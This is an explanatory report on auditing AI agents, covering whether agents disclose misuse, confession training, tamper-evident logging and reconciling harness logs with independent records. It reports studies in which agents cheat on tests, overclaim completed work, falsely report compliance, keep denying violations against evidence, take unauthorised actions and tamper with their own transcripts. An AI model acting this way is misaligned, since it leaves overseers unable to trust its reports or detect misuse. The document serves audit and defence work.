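Agents do volunteer damaging information, sometimes reliably. In Ozer and Nti's experiment, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never cheated, and they told the user about the contradictory test in 238 of 240 episodes. Kimi K3 cheated often, but it disclosed the conflict at least partly every time and usually asked the user to correct the test.

A model's reasoning can reveal more than its final answer. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) examines 6,743 trials in which an agent recommended a supplier without a required certificate. The agent's stated reasoning mentioned the rule in 96 per cent of these trials. Some agents said they were overriding the rule, while others mentioned it but gave no reason for breaking it. A principal who receives only the recommendation would not see that the agent had mentioned the rule at all.

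Developers can also train models to admit faults. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a method in which the model first answers the user, then writes a *confession* on request. The confession lists the instructions that the answer should have followed, assesses whether the answer followed each one and notes any uncertainties. During training, a separate scorer rewards the confession only for honesty, and nothing in it affects the reward for the main answer.

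Ordinary training can penalize a model for admitting failure, because a grader may score a confident false answer higher than an honest account. Under the confession method, a model that cheats can keep the reward for cheating and earn another for admitting it. In a passage that Willison (2026) reproduces, Boaz Barak and three colleagues at OpenAI compare this to an "anonymous tip line" through which the model can turn itself in.

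OpenAI tested the method on a version of GPT-5 Thinking, using tasks designed to provoke misbehaviour. On average, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in 4.4 per cent of cases. This is a share of all cases, including those in which the model complied. The model would have concealed about 9 per cent of its violations if it had broken its instructions half the time, and 44 per cent if it had broken them a tenth of the time.

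OpenAI attributes most of the missed confessions to confusion, for example when the instructions were ambiguous or the model had not realised it had made a mistake. A confession cannot reveal what the model failed to notice. OpenAI also describes the experiments as small. The operator normally requests and receives the confession, so a dishonest operator could simply not ask for one or could withhold the result.

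Rewarding honesty has not eliminated overclaiming so far. Smyth and colleagues note that OpenAI had trained its o3 model on impossible tasks and rewarded it for admitting failure. The three GPT-5.6 models in their study were released after that work but still gave misleading reports in 205 of 219 incomplete reviews.

Prompting an agent to check its own work can make its account more accurate. Xu and colleagues monitored the internal activity of three small open models for signs that the model was about to make a false report. When the signs were strong, their software prompted the agent to review what it had done and revise its account. This reduced false reports of completion by 40.6 per cent on average, so more than half remained.

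### Why average accuracy misleads

An agent's reports could be 99 per cent accurate overall and still give an auditor almost no information about misuse, because the errors may occur mainly in the runs where there is something to hide. This is a *selection problem* because the runs that matter to the auditor are unlike those that make up most of the average.

Suppose two agents each complete 1,000 runs, 10 of which involve misuse. The first reports accurately on all 990 runs without misuse but conceals 9 of the 10 cases of misuse. The second discloses 9 of the 10 cases but makes small mistakes, such as a wrong file count, in 50 of its reports on runs without misuse.

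| | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate reports | 991 of 1,000 (99.1%) | 949 of 1,000 (94.9%) |
| Reports that disclose no misuse | 999 | 991 |
| Misuse behind those reports | 9 (0.9%) | 1 (0.1%) |

The second agent has the worse average, but a clean report from it is much better evidence that no misuse occurred. The useful number is the disclosure rate among runs with misuse, which corresponds to *d* in the formula for a clean log.

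There is some direct evidence that models that break rules more often are less likely to report it. *Unfinished-Bench* (2026) classifies the final reports that 12 models wrote after breaking a rule. Six models with many violations disclosed the violation in only 1 to 9 of the 19 or 20 runs judged for each model, while each of the other six did so in most of its runs. Gemma 4 26B falsely reported that it had complied in 12 of its 20 runs. An average over all 12 models' reports would therefore be most misleading for the models that break rules most often.

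Models differ in how often they disclose their violations. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, the share of violations that a model's reasoning left out did not correspond to how often the model broke the rule. In *The Agent Knew*, Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram (2026) found that when four open models knowingly took unauthorised actions, the share of their reports that were false ranged from 5 to 71 per cent, depending on the model. An auditor therefore needs a disclosure rate for the particular model, measured in situations like the one under investigation.

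That rate is hard to measure in real use, because someone must already know about the misuse to count the reports that concealed it. Tang and colleagues' data, for example, include only the problems a developer detected. Experimenters avoid this difficulty by arranging the violation or recording it independently, but a model may behave differently if it recognises a test.

Automated checking can catch some false reports. Yang and colleagues built a detector that compares each claim with the transcript of the run. In a test on 2,356 claims, it flagged 87 per cent of those that people had judged unfaithful, and 91 per cent of its flags were correct. These figures exclude claims that the transcript could not settle. The detector also relies on the transcript being accurate, but a harness can write a false log, and some agents tampered with their own transcripts in the July 2026 break-in at Hugging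 Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

### Which false claims testing can expose

An agent can overstate or understate its abilities. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) proves that testing affects these two kinds of false claim differently.

Suppose an agent claims that it can distinguish two invoices that differ by one digit, but they look identical to it. A tester who can see the difference asks it to copy each invoice. The agent can't tell which invoice it is copying, so it has to write the same thing both times. Whatever it writes, at least one copy will be wrong, which refutes its claim.

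Now suppose the agent can see the difference but claims that it cannot. It can give the same response to both invoices, just as an agent that really cannot tell them apart would, so no further test of its behaviour can refute the claim.

The proof assumes that an agent's response depends only on what it perceives in each test, not on memory of earlier tests. It also concerns the ability to tell things apart, whereas a work report is about past actions. But the proof offers a useful parallel. When the firm's agent reports that it has finished the forecasting model, the firm can run the model to see whether it works. But if the agent reports that it used no other accounts, it can keep answering as an innocent agent would, however long the firm questions it.

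Unlike abilities, actions can leave traces outside the agent's own account. For example, the payroll database may have logged a visit that the agent denies. Mahran also shows that if a system controls one source of information about itself, and the evaluator compares that source with others the system cannot influence, the system can hide only what all the others miss.

Misuse can involve over-claiming, such as billing for work that nobody did, or under-claiming, such as leaving a purchase out of a report. The firm can check billed work by asking to see the results, but it may never discover an omitted purchase by asking the agent more questions.

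### Admissions, denials and silence

**An admission** is usually the most informative of the three, especially if it includes details the auditor can check, such as the time and amount of a purchase. But agents can confess to things they did not do, and when misuse is rare, false admissions can outnumber true ones. Suppose 10 of 1,000 runs involve misuse, and the agent admits to 9 of them but also makes false admissions in 1 per cent of the 990 runs without misuse. Then about 10 of its 19 admissions are false.

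When a user presses an agent, it may make concessions that the evidence does not support. Yang and colleagues began with 395 claims that agents had conceded when challenged, and for 56 of them the records were not enough to establish what had happened. An auditor should therefore ask an open question, such as which credentials the agent used, before asking about a particular password.

An admission may also be incomplete. In Ozer and Nti's experiment, 117 of the 259 disclosures were partial. In some reports, the agent called the contradictory test a "compatibility value" without acknowledging that satisfying it broke the specification. An agent's admission to one unapproved purchase is good evidence that it made that purchase, but gives no reason to believe it was the only one.

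A denial, like a clean log, is weak evidence that no misuse occurred unless the agent would probably have disclosed it. Repeating the question may add little, since three of the four models Lu and colleagues tested maintained their denials even when shown evidence. A specific denial is more useful than a general one because it can be compared with outside records. For example, a supplier's order history could disprove the claim "I used no account except the purchasing card."

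The meaning of an agent's silence depends on what the principal asked for. If the firm asked only for a summary of the forecasting work, a report that doesn't mention the payroll database doesn't show whether the agent opened it. Even a direct request may not produce an answer. When Smyth and colleagues asked agents to explain the scope of their reviews, the agents still didn't mention the gap in 213 of the 774 incomplete runs. A principal can make silence more informative by requiring a separate entry for every account, credential and purchase, with "none" entered where there was nothing to report. A missing entry would then breach the reporting rules, though it still wouldn't show that the agent had misused anything.

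## What signatures and hash chains prove about a log

An examiner who can't rely on the agent's own account will usually turn next to the harness log and want to know whether anyone has altered it. The methods suppliers use to protect their logs make them *tamper-evident*, meaning that someone can still change or delete entries but a check will reveal it, though suppliers often describe the logs as "tamper-proof". Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, consider it impractical to stop a dishonest log-keeper from destroying records, and aim only to detect the tampering.

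### Chaining the entries

A *hash function* turns data of any length into a short fingerprint. The same input always gives the same fingerprint, and a good hash function makes it infeasible to find two different inputs that share one.

Separate fingerprints for each entry would achieve little, because someone could delete an entry together with its fingerprint. A *hash chain* mixes each fingerprint into the next. Crosby and Wallach give the rule as

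*C*ᵢ = *H*(*C*ᵢ₋₁ ‖ *X*ᵢ)

where *X*ᵢ is the new entry, *C*ᵢ₋₁ is the previous fingerprint, ‖ means "joined to" and *H* is the hash function. Each fingerprint therefore depends on every entry so far.

Suppose the forecasting agent makes four purchases, one of them unapproved. A toy hash chain, simple enough to check by hand, produces each fingerprint by multiplying the previous one by seven, adding the purchase amount and keeping the last three digits.

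| Entry | Purchase | Calculation | Fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weather data, $1,200 | 7 × 0 + 1,200 = 1,200 | 200 |
| 2 | Software licence, $350 | 7 × 200 + 350 = 1,750 | 750 |
| 3 | Unapproved maps, $275 | 7 × 750 + 275 = 5,525 | 525 |
| 4 | Holiday calendar, $80 | 7 × 525 + 80 = 3,755 | 755 |

A real hash function has to be much better than this one, which would give a first purchase of $200 the same fingerprint as one of $1,200. But the toy chain is good enough to show what happens when somebody tampers with the log:

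| Alteration | What the checker finds | Does the chain alone expose it? | Does it help if someone else holds 755? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change entry 3 to $25 | Entry 3 should have 275 but has 525 | Yes | Not needed |
| Delete entry 3 | Entry 4 should have 330 but has 755 | Yes | Not needed |
| Cut off entry 4 | 200, 750 and 525 are all correct | No | Yes, because the log now ends in 525 |
| Change entry 3 to $25 and recalculate the chain | 200, 750, 275 and 005 are all correct | No | Yes, because the log now ends in 005 |

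The hash function is public, so anyone who can write to the log can change an entry and recalculate the chain. A chain with no key and no outside copy of its last hash therefore mainly detects accidents and careless tampering.

Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, found similar gaps when they tampered with a log of 10,000 simulated agent actions. They edited, deleted or reordered entries at ten positions. The chain exposed every reordering, but it missed an edit or deletion of the last entry, because each entry stores the fingerprint of the one before it and no entry follows the last. They also forked the log at ten positions, each time creating two incompatible versions with the same beginning. The chain exposed none of the forks, because each version was internally consistent.

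### Adding a secret key

To stop an intruder from recalculating the chain, the writer can use a *message authentication code*, a fingerprint that nobody can produce without a secret key. Fernandez (2026), in *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty*, used this method for a log of human decisions about whether a halted agent could resume. The code for each entry is

*code*ᵢ = HMAC(*K*, *i* ‖ *X*ᵢ ‖ *code*ᵢ₋₁)

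where *K* is the key, *i* is the entry's number and HMAC is a standard way to combine a key with a hash function.

Fernandez tampered with ten-entry logs in five ways, 100 times each:

- changing a field in a middle entry
- deleting a middle entry
- swapping the first two entries
- replacing a code with random characters
- forging the first entry's code and updating the second entry to match.

The check exposed all 500 alterations. That result is mathematically expected, so the test is mainly evidence that the software works as designed. The simulated attacker never had the key, and Fernandez did not test cutting off the end of the log. A keyed chain alone would not expose this kind of cut, because the first nine entries of a valid ten-entry chain also form a valid chain.

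The result also does not cover a writer who holds the key. That person can change an entry and recalculate the codes for everything after it, as anyone could in the toy example. The harness needs the key to add entries, and the operator normally controls the harness. A keyed chain therefore protects the log well against an agent that cannot reach the key, but not against the operator.

In *BioFirewall*, Ali, Delhibabu and Nelson (2026) acknowledge this limit in their system, which screens AI-generated plans for editing genomes. The same administrator controls the log and the program that verifies it, and could rewrite the log from any point and recompute the chain. They conclude that the chain detects accidental damage and tampering by people without that control, "but not a privileged rewrite". BioFirewall can add a key to the chain, which protects against someone who can edit the stored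 log but doesn't have the key. Detecting a rewrite by the administrator would require a second party to hold the latest fingerprint. The software allows for this, but Ali and colleagues do not run a service that holds the fingerprints.

Message authentication codes are also weak evidence in a dispute, because the key that checks a code can create one. An auditor who can verify the log could therefore forge it. A *digital signature* avoids this by using a private key to sign and a public key to check. It ties an entry to whoever holds the private key, but that person can still sign a second version of the log. *BioFirewall* recommends that a separate service hold the signing key and that the party who verifies signatures be unable to make them. The released version instead signs its approval documents with a secret key stored in the same process as the screening software.

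*From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (2026) describes a log for coding agents that keeps its signing keys outside the agent's workspace. An agent without the keys cannot forge entries unnoticed, but the paper states that this gives no such assurance about whoever holds them.

### Keys that change after every entry

An intruder who takes over the logging machine may find the key there. In *Forward-Security in Private-Key Cryptography* (2001; first version 1998), Bellare and Yee studied how to limit the damage. Their work underlies what is now called *forward integrity*, which means that someone who steals the current key still cannot alter earlier entries without detection.

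Schneier and Kelsey (1999), in *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics*, described a cheap way to achieve this. The logging machine shares a starting key, *A*₀, with a trusted computer elsewhere. After each entry, it hashes the key to get the next one and erases the old key:

*A*ⱼ₊₁ = *H*(*A*ⱼ)

An intruder who breaks in after the third purchase finds the key for the fourth entry but cannot work out the earlier keys, because nobody can feasibly run the hash function backwards. The trusted computer still has *A*₀, so it can calculate every key and check the whole log.

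Schneier and Kelsey set out the limits in an earlier version, *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*. After a break-in, the machine will log whatever the intruder wants. The method cannot prevent deletion, and can detect it only if the machine eventually contacts the trusted computer. If the two always have a fast, reliable connection, the machine can simply send each entry to the trusted computer immediately. Schneier and Kelsey mention that Cliff Stoll had connected a printer to a networked computer to get a log that an intruder could not erase.

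In *A New Approach to Secure Logging*, Ma and Tsudik pointed out that an intruder can still cut off the newest entries, which are most likely to show the break-in. The trusted computer won't detect this unless it has a count of how many entries to expect. Their solution combines the signatures into one running signature and erases the individual ones, so the intruder cannot recover a valid signature for a shorter log.

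These schemes work only if the logging machine follows the protocol until the break-in and erases its old keys. They suit a harness that an agent compromises halfway through a run. An operator who plans to cheat can keep a copy of *A*₀ on day 1 and use it to rewrite the log on day 30.

### Short proofs for long logs

With a chain, a client who wants to check one old entry has to process every later entry as well. Crosby and Wallach use a tree instead, as do many later systems. transparency.dev's *Verifiable data structures* illustrates the idea with four records, and the same arrangement works for the four purchases:

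1. The log-keeper hashes each purchase to get four fingerprints, *F*₁ to *F*₄.
2. It hashes *F*₁ and *F*₂ together to get *F*₁₂, and *F*₃ and *F*₄ to get *F*₃₄.
3. It hashes *F*₁₂ and *F*₃₄ together to get a single fingerprint for the whole log, the *root*.

To prove that the root covers the maps purchase, the log-keeper provides that entry, *F*₄ and *F*₁₂. The client hashes the entry to get *F*₃, hashes *F*₃ together with *F*₄, then hashes the result together with *F*₁₂ and compares the final hash with the root it already holds. The client can do this without seeing the other purchases.

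Doubling the number of entries adds only about one fingerprint to the proof. For a log of 80 million events, Crosby and Wallach's prototype produced a proof of about 3 kilobytes, while a hash chain might need 800 megabytes. The prototype handled 1,750 events a second on one processor core.

The log-keeper can also prove that today's log contains all of yesterday's entries unchanged. If each branch of the tree is labeled with the largest payment under that branch, the log-keeper can answer a request for every logged payment above $1,000 and prove that it left none out, though this proof doesn't cover payments that were never logged.

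Crosby and Wallach assume that the log-keeper may be dishonest from the start, so their method suits a suspect operator better than forward integrity does. But it works only if somebody keeps asking for proofs. A log-keeper that knows nobody will check a particular root can alter the entries under it. It can also show different roots to different clients, who will discover the difference only if they compare roots.

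### Anchoring and the window it leaves open

If someone outside the operator's control holds a recent fingerprint or root of a log, it is possible to detect whether the log has been rewritten or shortened. Giving them one is called *anchoring*. They need only the fingerprint or root, so the operator can keep the entries confidential.

Anchoring does not protect entries written since the last anchor. If the operator anchors the log at noon and again at one o'clock, someone who controls the log at 12:50 can rewrite everything since noon, and the one o'clock anchor will match the false version.

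Bindschaedler and colleagues' recorder groups actions into batches, builds a tree for each batch and posts a 32-byte fingerprint to a public blockchain, a shared ledger that no single organisation controls. With anchoring, it exposed all ten forks that the chain had missed. They estimated the cost of recording 100,000 actions at one per second, using measured transaction sizes and assumed prices:

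| Actions per anchor | Window | Cost on a low-fee network linked to Ethereum | Cost on Ethereum itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 seconds | $22.95 | $68,850 |
| 100 | 100 seconds | $2.30 | $6,885 |
| 1,000 | About 17 minutes | $0.23 | $689 |

The recorder added little delay. Its median time per action was about 48 microseconds, compared with 20 for ordinary logging, and it stored 512 bytes per action instead of 272. These figures come mostly from simulated work, and real agents act in bursts, so the window before records are anchored would vary. If the blockchain is unavailable, the agent keeps working and the window grows. An operator can also delay an anchor on purpose, so someone has to watch for late anchors.

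How often the operator should anchor the log depends on what the agent can do. *AuthGuard-R* (2026), a design for robots controlled by language models, suggests anchoring after every privileged action in high-risk settings, but only at the end of each mission in a low-risk simulator. For the forecasting agent, the operator could anchor after every purchase and once an hour for everything else.

A blockchain is often unnecessary. Bindschaedler and colleagues say a timestamping service or a public log may be cheaper and simpler if both sides agree in advance to trust it. In the forecasting example, the operator could send the firm a signed fingerprint after each purchase. The signature would stop the firm from inventing a fingerprint later, and the firm's copy would expose a rewritten log.

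*Names Are Not Objects* (2026) uses a similar idea for coding agents. A program between the agent and its tools signs each log entry and returns a receipt. Anyone who keeps the latest receipt can later show whether the end of the log is missing. The receipt is less useful if the only copy is in a workspace that the suspect can erase.

### What trusted hardware adds

Even an anchored log can be missing actions that the harness never recorded, as Zhao and colleagues' proof implies. It can also contain false entries like those Dai and colleagues planted.

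A *hardware security module* signs data without releasing the private key, so an administrator can't copy the key. But anyone with permission to request signatures can still have the module sign a false entry.

A *trusted execution environment* is a protected area of a processor that can provide signed evidence of which program it is running. Bindschaedler and colleagues propose running the gateway for the agent's tool calls inside one, but have not built this yet. An auditor could then check that the gateway ran a published version of the software, instead of trusting the operator not to have switched off the recording.

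Even then, the agent might bypass the gateway to reach a tool, or someone might steal the key that signs the hardware's evidence. Crosby and Wallach also note that the hardware must withstand an attacker with complete physical access to it, which an operator with its own servers would have. A gateway that works perfectly can still record a false reply from a tool.

### Questions for a supplier of "tamper-proof logs"

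1. **Who can use the signing key?** If the operator's administrators can, the signatures do not protect the log against them.
2. **Who outside the company holds the latest fingerprint?** The auditor should be able to get it directly from that party.
3. **What is the longest gap between anchors, and who checks for late ones?** Anyone who controls the log can rewrite the entries made during that gap.
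4. **Will the check detect missing entries at the end?** Ask the supplier to delete the last ten entries from a copy and run it.
5. **Which fields does the fingerprint cover?** In Dai and colleagues' design it omits the timestamp, so someone could change the recorded time of an approval without breaking the chain.
6. **Can an auditor verify the log without the supplier's secret key or software?** If not, the auditor is still relying on the supplier.
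7. **Who keeps a second copy of the full entries?** A fingerprint cannot restore a lost log.
8. **What can the agent do without creating an entry?** If the answer is "nothing", ask what blocks every other route to the card, the GPUs and the files.

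## Checking a log against a record written by someone else

A valid hash chain does not show that the harness recorded events truthfully. An auditor can test this by comparing the log with a record of the same events written by something other than the harness. Dai and colleagues tried this in detail in *Hearsay*, using agents that fix software faults.

### What harnesses record today

Dai and colleagues first examined 16 open-source agent frameworks, including OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. None kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the framework. Thirteen kept no suitable record, and the other three kept logs that the framework itself wrote. One of those logs had a checksum, which the framework also computed.

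A language model reached the verdicts and had to quote a file and line for each. A model from another company agreed with 15 of the 16 and gave partial credit on the other. People didn't check this particular finding, and it doesn't cover products whose source code is private, such as Claude Code.

Dai and colleagues tested what a hash chain would add by modifying a coding harness called aider to write false records in 28 runs. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply. In the other 14 it added a claim, never produced by the model, that every test had passed. The hash chain verified on all 28 records.

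Records can also be wrong without any interference. SWE-agent, a widely used harness, accepts one tool call at a time. If the model sends three together, SWE-agent rejects the reply, asks for a single call, and saves neither the reply nor its own response. It dropped replies in 19 of 28 unmodified runs with GPT-5.5. Of the 412 tool calls the model made, 37 were missing from the saved records. Most of these were sent together with other calls or had an input that SWE-agent rejects.

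The refused calls had not been carried out, so these gaps did not hide any misuse. But the records looked complete, so an auditor checking what the agent had tried to do would have had no reason to suspect a gap. Dai and colleagues found that 33 of 365 unaltered records from five harnesses would mislead a reader, and 31 of those 33 came from SWE-agent.

### What a careful reader can tell from the log

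To test whether a skilled reader could notice a false record from its contents, Dai and colleagues gave harness records to three language models and a panel of volunteers. Each record came with two documents from outside the harness: the output of a failing test before the run and a list of the code changes at the end.

The readers had to name the fault the agent had worked on, cite their evidence, and judge whether someone had altered the record. For the last task, Dai and colleagues removed, changed or added one entry in each of 115 records. They refined the changes until a model that saw both versions side by side could not reliably pick the altered one.

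| Reader | Named the fault | Flagged altered records | Flagged unaltered records | Citations it called corroborated | Citations that were corroborated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 91% | 49% | 5% | 87% | 69% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74% | 85% | 42% | 96% | 41% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 81% | 49% | 20% | 94% | 48% |
| Volunteers | 11 of 14 tasks | 37% | 10% | Not measured | Not measured |

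The records helped the models understand the work, since they named the fault in at most 17 per cent of runs from the final code alone. The records were much less useful for detecting alterations. Gemini caught the most, but it also flagged two in five of the unaltered records.

All three models also overstated the share of their citations that were corroborated, by 18 to 55 percentage points. The standard was generous, since a citation counted as corroborated if it rested on anything other than the agent's own words, including tool output that the harness had filed. Only 16 to 22 per cent of the citations rested on material from outside the harness. An auditor who uses a model to read logs should therefore determine separately who wrote each passage the model cites.

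Omissions were especially hard to detect. When Dai and colleagues asked directly whether each aider record was faithful, Claude Sonnet 5 flagged 7 of the 14 records with a missing reply, but also 5 of 13 faithful ones. DeepSeek flagged faithful records more often than incomplete ones. Claude flagged all 14 records with the invented sentence, but when asked only what had happened in the run, it quoted that sentence every time as the agent's own report.

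### Comparing the log with an outside record

A harness has to call the model, and it has to act on a computer. Dai and colleagues recorded both, then compared the results with the harness's log:

1. **Record outside the harness.** A separate program, the logging proxy, saved every request to the model and every reply. Another recorded each program that started and each file that changed. Together these records formed the *ledger*.
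2. **Split both records into units.** A unit was one piece of model text, one tool request or one tool result.
3. **Look up each ledger unit in the log.** A missing unit was an omission.
4. **Look up each log unit in the ledger.** A unit with no counterpart was a fabrication or a rewrite.
5. **Set aside text that the harness may properly write itself.** These exemptions depended on where the text appeared, never on its wording, since a dishonest harness could copy any permitted wording.

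The comparison detected all 28 false aider records. Dai and colleagues then tested the comparison as an auditor would use it, on one record at a time and without the unaltered original.

| Records | Altered records flagged | Unaltered records wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek runs, five harnesses | 109 of 115 | 1 of 115 |
| GPT-5.5 runs, three harnesses, all rules fixed first | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 |
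| GPT-5.5 runs, two more harnesses, same rules | 52 of 56 | 0 of 56 |

The false-alarm figure in the first row is too low because Dai and colleagues wrote some of the exemptions after reading those records. With only the exemptions they had named beforehand, the comparison wrongly flagged 37 of the 115. Most of these false alarms occurred because the last tool result of a run never goes back to the model, so it doesn't appear in the model traffic.

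The second row is stronger evidence because Dai and colleagues fixed every rule and exemption before the runs began. The comparison also found gaps in 15 of the 84 unaltered records, which were real omissions by SWE-agent. In the third row, their preregistered scoring program could not properly read one harness's database and would have given 47 of 56. They later corrected how the program read it.

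A comparison that never raises an alarm might be too lenient, so Dai and colleagues compared 199 unaltered records with the ledger of a different task. The rules flagged all 199.

#### What the comparison missed

One of the two misses in the second row was a final test result that someone had changed from "FAILED" to "PASSED". The model never received that result, so the model traffic contained no copy to compare it with. Other misses were in places the rules did not cover, such as the prompts that a harness writes.

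Dai and colleagues also gave a model the rules and the ledger and asked it to add an undetectable false entry to each of 100 records. The 65 attempts that used new text all failed, but the 35 that repeated a genuine sentence all succeeded because the rules checked only whether the sentence was in the ledger, not how often it appeared. The researchers then tightened the rules so that each ledger entry could usually support only one log entry. The revised rules caught all 50 attempts in the second round but also flagged 2 of 21 unaltered records from one harness.

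A harness can also mislead the model. In another experiment, the harness replaced a failing test result with a pass before either the model or the log received it. The false result then appeared in both the log and the record of model traffic, so the two agreed. But the operating-system record still held the test program's exit code, a number that indicates success or failure. Checking that code exposed the false result in all 11 runs that had a failure to hide, and raised no alarm in 14 comparison runs.

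In two of these runs, the fault remained at the end. From the harness's record, Claude Sonnet 5 correctly judged it unfixed both times, but it changed both answers when it also received the ledger, which repeated the false pass. The equivalent for a purchase would be a harness that reports to the model that a $1,200 dataset cost $200. The model provider's copy of the conversation would match the log, and only the seller or card issuer would have the real price.

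#### Who can rewrite the ledger

Dai and colleagues assumed that the operator of the ledger was honest. An operator who controls both records can make them agree, so the researchers looked for a copy outside the operator's control. Model providers may store the calls they receive. For the 84 runs in the second row of results, the provider returned copies of all 708 calls, and every one was identical to the ledger. For the two harnesses tested later, the provider returned copies of only 426 of the 584 calls. Those copies also matched, but the researchers had no outside copies to confirm the other 158 calls.

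The ledger and proxy added modest overhead. The ledger needed 1.08 times as much storage as the records it checked, counting one copy of each record. In practice it took 2.78 times as much, because two harnesses rewrote their whole file at every step and Dai and colleagues kept every version. The proxy added about a millisecond to each call.

These were coding tasks of at most seven minutes, so the detection rates do not apply directly to a month of purchases or database queries. The same method can still be used there if someone else records the purchases or queries.

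### A gap in a commercial audit log

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that can read a company's documents. When it opens a file for someone, the customer's audit log should name the file. In July 2025 Zack Korman, who works at the security company Pistachio, noticed that the name was sometimes missing. According to Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You*, he was testing a product that relied on the log, and an ordinary request to Copilot could be enough to keep a file's name out of it.

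Following a retest of the product, *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (Office 365 for IT Pros, 2025) explained that Copilot's audit entry could lack the name of the file. An investigator could therefore have found a record of the conversation without learning which document Copilot had read. A test of the log's integrity would not have revealed the omission.

The disclosure was slow:

| Date | Event |
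|---|---|
| August 2024 | Michael Bargury, of the security company Zenity, describes the problem at the Black Hat conference |
| 4 July 2025 | Korman finds it independently and reports it to Microsoft |
| 10 July 2025 | Korman notices that Copilot's behaviour has changed, though Microsoft has not announced a fix |
| 14 August 2025 | Microsoft tells Korman that it does not plan to notify customers |
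| 17 August 2025 | Microsoft completes the fix |
| 19 August 2025 | Korman's account is public |

Microsoft rated the flaw "important" but did not give it a CVE, a public identifier that helps customers track security flaws. heise online's *AI assistant* reports that customers' logs may have been wrong for months, with no way to recover the missing access records. OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Flaw Enables Undetectable Access to Sensitive Files* (2025), an entry in its collection of AI incidents, says that no specific harm was known. But an investigator would have needed the missing file names to find any harm.

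By design, the audit log listed a file that Copilot opened under Copilot's activity, and not also as an ordinary file access by the user. If Copilot's entry lacked the file's name, there was no ordinary entry to compare it with that could have filled the gap.

Datadog Security Labs soon found another gap, in Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents. For *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026), its researchers created an agent, changed its settings, waited 24 hours and compared the log with their own list of changes. The log was missing four kinds of change that Microsoft had documented as logged. One removed the requirement to sign in before using the agent, and another turned off the recording of its conversations.

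Microsoft fixed all four by October 2025. When Datadog Security Labs retested in November, two were missing again, and in March 2026 Microsoft reported that its engineers could not reproduce the problem. So a log that passes a test once may fail it after a later software update. Customers could still use sign-in records to find out who had been working in Copilot Studio, but not which settings each person had changed.

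### How to reconcile two records

Reconciliation means comparing two records in both directions to find what each has and the other lacks. Accountants do this with bank statements. In the forecasting example, an auditor could compare the harness log with the card issuer's list of charges. Suppose the two records look like this:

| Harness log | Card issuer's list | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Day 12: weather data, $1,200 | Day 12: weather data seller, $1,200 | Match |
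| Day 15: software licence, $350 | Day 17: software seller, $350 | Match, if the rules allow two days for the charge to arrive |
| Day 16: software licence, $350 | None | In the log only |
| None | Day 18: satellite image seller, $350 | In the issuer's list only |
| Day 20: holiday calendar, $80 | Day 20: calendar seller, $80 | Match |

Both records total $1,980, so comparing the totals would not reveal a problem. Matching on the amount alone would also fail, because it would pair the log entry for the second licence with the charge for the satellite images. If one charge could match several log entries, the licence charge on day 17 would confirm both licences, just as a genuine sentence confirmed its copies in Dai and colleagues' test.

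A careful reconciliation might go as follows.

1. **Get the independent record directly from its writer.** The list should cover every charge on the card, including any that the operator does not mention, and should run for several days after the period ends so that late charges appear.
2. **Fix the rules before opening either record.** The auditor decides what counts as one purchase, which details must match, how much delay to allow and which differences to exempt. An auditor who adds exemptions after seeing the differences can explain away almost anything.
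3. **Match each event once, in both directions.** Going from the issuer's list to the log finds omissions. Going from the log to the list finds fabrications.
4. **Investigate what is left over.** The second licence might be an invented purchase, a declined payment or a charge that has not arrived yet. The satellite images might be an unlogged purchase by the agent, or a purchase by a person with the same card.
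5. **Test the comparison itself.** The auditor can make a small purchase through the agent and see whether it appears in both records, then run the rules on the wrong month's list, which should produce many mismatches.

A match shows that the purchase happened. To find out whether anyone approved it, the auditor also has to compare the issuer's list with the grants.

Deliberate omissions are also harder to spot when there are many leftovers. If the harness routinely drops entries through a bug, as SWE-agent did, one more missing entry looks like the rest. The operator should therefore fix such bugs instead of adding exemptions for them.

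### Where to put the independent recorder

An independent record is most useful when its writer sits at the point where the agent's action takes effect. No single point captures everything:

| Recording point | What it can record | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Payment gateway or card issuer | Each charge, its amount and the seller | Orders through a supplier account with its own payment method |
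| Mail server | Senders, recipients and attachments | Files that leave through chat, web forms or another mail service |
| Identity server | Sign-ins, grants and the tokens issued | What the agent does after signing in, and any use of a password it found |
| Network | Which outside addresses the agent contacts, when, and how much data it sends | The contents of encrypted traffic, and anything that stays on one machine |
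| Operating system | Programs started, files changed and exit codes | What happens inside a remote service |
| Model provider | Requests to the model and its replies | Whether a tool result in the conversation is true |

The right record to check depends on the suspected misuse. The card issuer is the best source for an unapproved purchase, but it has no information about a stolen customer file. For that, an auditor would want the file server's access records and the network's record of outgoing data. The identity server's records could help show whose credentials the agent used.

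*Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) proposes that each outside service produce a signed receipt for an agent's request. The agent presents the service with a token containing the owner's public encryption key, and a signature on the token prevents the agent from substituting another key. The service signs a description of the request, encrypts it so that only the owner can read it, and publishes it in a public log. The owner later finds the receipts for that token and decrypts them, without relying on the agent or its operator.

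Many products that issue "receipts" keep the signing key somewhere less independent. Figuera reviewed several and found keys held by the agent's own platform, a program running beside the agent, or a gateway the operator controls. Receipts signed with these keys are self-reports if the operator is under suspicion.

Figuera acknowledges that services have little reason to issue receipts today, that a service could collude with the operator, and that an agent that never calls a participating service leaves no receipt. The design works only if at least one service the agent uses is honest, and even then it reveals only what happened at that service.

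#### Routes around the recorder

A recorder misses anything that bypasses it. For their GPT-5.5 runs, Dai and colleagues placed each harness in an isolated network whose only exit was through the logging proxy, and no outside connection succeeded. An operator can check its own setup by trying to reach the model, the internet and the payment service directly from the agent's machine, all of which should fail.

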